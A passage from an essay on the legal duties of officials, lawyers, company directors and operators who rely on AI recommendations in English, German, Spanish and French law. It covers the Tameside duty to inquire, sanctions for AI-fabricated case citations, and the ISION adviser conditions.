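A public authority whose staff are meaningfully involved must still reach its decisions lawfully. In England this includes a duty to inquire, from the *Tameside* case (reported in 1977). Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies that duty to officials who rely on AI.

The case arose after a newly elected council in Tameside decided to keep its selective grammar schools, which the previous council had agreed to replace. The new council had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to help. The education minister thought there was too little time and ordered the council to carry out the previous council's plan.

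Lord Diplock, one of the judges, examined whether the minister had asked the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the council was acting unreasonably, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. Although the minister knew about the teachers' threat, he had not informed himself adequately because he had not found out whether the council could manage reasonably well without them.

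Both parts of this test are useful for judging a machine's recommendation. Suppose 2% of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and a program flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones as possible fraud. That makes 180 correct flags and 490 false ones, so about 73% of the flagged claimants are honest. An official should therefore ask whether the claimant committed fraud, rather than whether the program flagged the claim. To answer that, the official needs to know the 73% figure, and then needs evidence about the claimant.

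Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How far it must go depends on the law it is applying and how heavily it relies on the system. Someone in the authority should know what data developers trained the system on, whether it was designed for this purpose and how it performed in tests, though the official does not need to know how it processes a claim. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns that councils may struggle to defend decisions if they cannot explain where key inputs came from or how good they are.

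The duty is less demanding than it sounds. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court confirmed that the choice of what to investigate is mainly the authority's. The law does not require every inquiry that would be sensible. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, a threshold lawyers call the *Wednesbury* standard.

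The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the existing standard of review is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that courts can keep that standard, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more irrational it becomes not to know whether the system works. The two approaches could lead to the same result in many cases, but Craig's would probably protect people better when an authority has made only poor inquiries, since a court applying the existing standard might accept them.

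Courts can already require officials to inquire more thoroughly when the stakes are high. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a 2025 High Court ruling that suggests the Home Secretary has a heavier duty to inquire before some decisions to detain migrants.

A vendor's secrecy is unlikely to excuse an authority that made no inquiries. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, which had used live facial recognition on crowds. The manufacturer kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court accepted that this might be understandable, but held that the police still had their own duty under equality law to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. An officer's check of each match was not enough either, because people also misidentify faces.

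An authority that fails in these duties usually has to take the decision again, even if the official who signed it was not personally at fault. But a claimant first has to discover that a machine was involved, which may be difficult. In a lecture, the UK Supreme Court judge Sales (2025) examined where judicial review is not yet well suited to scrutinising automated decisions.

### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

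Trust in a machine is a much weaker excuse when a lawyer submits an invented citation. Language models can produce a case name, a date and a convincing summary for a judgment that no court gave. The result may look right to an experienced lawyer, but anyone can expose the error by looking up the case.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had not realised that ChatGPT could make cases up. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them. He did not object to the use of AI as such.

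The leading English judgment is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, in which the High Court considered two sets of proceedings together in June 2025. In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that either her denial was untrue or she had included the fake cases deliberately. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the other side's costs. The High Court found enough evidence to begin contempt proceedings against her, but referred her to her professional regulator instead, partly because she was very junior and questions about her supervision were unanswered.

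The other case was a claim for about £89 million against a bank. Eighteen of the 45 authorities the claimant's side cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Looking up all 45 would have taken an hour and a half at two minutes each.

The court compared checking AI research with checking the work of a trainee or information from an internet search. Lawyers have to verify AI research against authoritative sources, even when they rely on research somebody else did with AI. Courts can respond to a breach of this duty with a public reprimand, a costs order, referral to a regulator or contempt proceedings, and in the worst cases can refer the lawyer to the police.

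These sanctions have not ended the problem. A database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases worldwide by the end of 2025, many involving people who represented themselves. It cannot include fabrications that nobody noticed, and it does not show how often lawyers make this mistake, because nobody knows how many documents they prepare with AI.

The break-even rule easily justifies a lawyer's duty to look up citations. The check catches nearly every invented case and almost never rejects a real one, so it is worthwhile even if the machine rarely invents cases. The lawyer can do it without understanding the model.

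Other mistakes in legal research take longer to find. The model may cite a real judgment that doesn't support the argument, which the lawyer can discover only by reading the judgment. It may also omit a more recent case that goes the other way. A lawyer who misses an obscure case has a reasonable excuse if they read every cited judgment and searched a good database for newer ones, but not if they simply trusted the model.

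### Directors and the ISION conditions

Company directors have long relied on advisers whose work they could not do themselves. In 2011 Germany's Federal Court of Justice set out when this protects them, in a case about board members of the internet company ISION who had relied on a law firm over an unlawful share issue. Directors who lack the necessary legal knowledge must:

- give the adviser a full account of the company's situation and the necessary documents;
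- choose an independent adviser who is qualified to answer the question;
- carefully check whether the advice is plausible.

The court explained in 2015 that directors carrying out the plausibility check should consider whether the adviser had all the necessary information, took it into account and answered, without contradictions, the questions a layperson would think of. The check does not require them to redo the legal analysis.

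*KI in der Leitungsentscheidung des Vorstands der Aktiengesellschaft* (Langenbucher, 2023) considers how these conditions apply to AI. One example is a bank's board that uses AI to predict how customers would react to branch closures.

The board may not be able to give the system full information. A lawyer who notices a missing document can ask for it, but a prediction program normally works with whatever data it receives. If the bank trained the program on closures in only one German state, it may predict badly elsewhere. It may also have no data about a new competitor or a sudden change in what customers want. Directors can meet this condition only if someone checks what is missing from the data.

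The second condition is difficult because a program has no professional qualification. Some German scholars doubt that software can count as an expert at all. Langenbucher thinks that the lack of certificates for AI should not be held against a board, but that directors must take account of them once they are established. Even then, a certificate would be weak evidence of how the software performs on the bank's own customers. The software may also not be independent, even though it has no career to protect, because the vendor wants to sell it and directors can keep changing the question until they like the answer. Langenbucher therefore argues that a result protects the board only if it is repeatable. This stops directors from relying on a favourable answer that came up by chance, but a biased system may repeat the same mistake every time.

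The plausibility check is the hardest condition to meet, because directors cannot follow an opaque system's reasoning or question it as they would a lawyer. Langenbucher considers the check even more important with AI than with legal advice, because a director who asks AI about the company's future is getting help with the director's own job rather than knowledge from another field.

German scholars disagree about what the check should involve. In Langenbucher's account, Elena Dubovitskaya and Annika Buchholz take the strictest view. German law does not let a board delegate its core leadership decisions, and they think a board can be sure of complying only if it uses explainable AI. Holger Fleischer and Florian Möslein want directors to learn how algorithms work. Langenbucher doubts that this reliably prevents people from trusting algorithms too much. She and Dirk Zetzsche want directors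 to look for the known weaknesses of AI instead of examining its code or retracing its calculations.

Langenbucher's account of Kreditech, a German lending company, shows what such questions can uncover. Kreditech's system found that an unusual font on an applicant's computer was a strong sign that they might not repay. An online casino used the font. The connection with gambling made sense, but a typesetter who had the font for work could have been refused a loan. A director would not need to understand the model to ask what else might explain such a pattern.

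This approach seems more useful than insisting on an explanation, since explanations of opaque models can be false or fail to reveal an error. But it assumes that directors can recognise the weak points, and a board that wants to close branches may be satisfied too easily. The bank could get better evidence from a trial. If the system predicts that 5% of customers will leave, the bank can close five branches with 2,000 customers each and check whether about 500 leave. If 1,500 leave, the board should not rely on the forecast for the remaining branches. A trial is harder to arrange for a one-off decision, such as a merger.

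Even when directors keep the final vote, Langenbucher calls their decision partly an illusion, because the more clearly the AI's forecast points to one answer, the less there is left to decide. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly about SCHUFA, but Langenbucher draws a different conclusion. She thinks the ban on delegation exists mainly to ensure that someone answers for the result, so a board complies if it takes care and accepts responsibility for what it decides with the machine.

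That could make a scapegoat of a radiologist who had no say in which software the hospital bought. It is fairer to directors, who can choose the system, pay to test it or decide not to use it.

Langenbucher rejects an "AI judgment rule" that would protect directors from liability for errors nobody could have detected. She also thinks they probably cannot defend themselves by arguing that people would have decided worse. Denying them that defense is reasonable if they knew nothing about the system's record when they relied on it. But if they had tested it carefully and found that its forecasts were better than their own, they had a good reason to follow it, and it seems harsh to disregard that.

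Directors may also be at fault for ignoring AI. Langenbucher thinks a board should generally consult a relevant AI system if the company already has it, it clearly improves the company's decisions, the data are good and errors would do little harm. For business decisions, German law gives directors more freedom as long as they act on adequate information, so they would have to use AI only if their information would be inadequate without it.

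### Control and compensation in Spain and France

When a decision harms someone outside the company, a court may have to work out who actually controlled it. Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta compares Spanish and French law on this point in a paper that Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents. She proposes four conditions for a person to have effective control:

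- access to the relevant information;
- a functional understanding of the system;
- a real possibility of contradicting it;
- effective power to intervene.

A court should also ask whether the person used that control. Silva Urdaneta treats records separately, because they help prove who had control but do not give it to anyone. A log may record that an employee clicked "approve" but not whether the employer would have tolerated a refusal.

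Poor oversight does not make someone liable unless it caused the harm. Causation is difficult to prove if even a careful reviewer might have missed the error. Silva Urdaneta points to the doctrine of loss of chance, under which a court can compensate someone for losing an opportunity to avoid harm. Suppose an employee approves a wrong decision without reading it, and it costs the victim €100,000. If a careful reviewer would have had a 40% chance of catching the error, a court could award €40,000. Tests with deliberately planted errors could help estimate that chance.

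An operator's lack of control does not automatically make the employer or developer liable. The court has to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered, such as the software's design or the time allowed for each review.

National rules on employers then affect the result. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, explains that a German business is liable for harm its staff cause only if it was itself at fault, although the law presumes this fault in some cases. The business must select, instruct and supervise its staff and, in principle, its AI systems, and must organise how staff and systems work together. French law is stricter towards employers, so victims there depend less on proving such a failure.

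The German duty covers only measures that are "possible" and "reasonable". Mayrhofer argues that courts should use research from other fields to decide which measures qualify. Evidence that people overlook rare errors could then count against a business that gave one employee thousands of cases to approve, even if it had told the employee to be careful.

### How the duties compare

The duties differ in how much of the system a person has to understand:

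| Duty | What the person or organisation must do | What they must know about the system | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection (UK) | Have a person assess each case before the decision takes effect | Its logic, limitations and risks, according to ICO | The decision counts as automated and needs safeguards |
| Duty to inquire (England) | Gather the information a rational decision needs | Its suitability and reliability, according to Huq | A court can overturn the decision |
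| Legal research (England) | Check cited cases against authoritative sources | Nothing, if they check the sources | Costs orders, professional discipline or contempt proceedings |
| ISION (Germany) | Inform and choose the adviser properly, and check plausibility | Disputed | The director may owe the company damages |
| Effective control (Spain and France) | Have real control and use it | How it functions, according to Silva Urdaneta | The person may owe compensation if the failure caused harm |

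None of the duties clearly requires anyone to retrace how an opaque system reached its answer. The view that boards may use only explainable AI for their core decisions comes closest to requiring this. In most cases, people can meet their duties by examining the inputs, the test results or the sources behind the output.

Meeting one duty does not guarantee meeting another. Suppose a housing officer reads every file, has full authority and sometimes departs from the program's recommendation, but nobody at the council has asked whether the program works for disabled applicants. The officer is meaningfully involved under data protection law, but on Huq's argument the council may have failed in its duty to inquire. Another council might test the program thoroughly and then give its officers ten seconds per file. Its decisions would probably count as automated, even though it could show how reliable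 the program is.

The duties also focus on how people decide rather than whether their involvement improves the results. The bail judges who did worse than the algorithm would probably have met most of these duties. Someone challenging a decision could ask for the reviewers' catch rate and false-override rate, but none of the duties explicitly requires an organisation to measure them.
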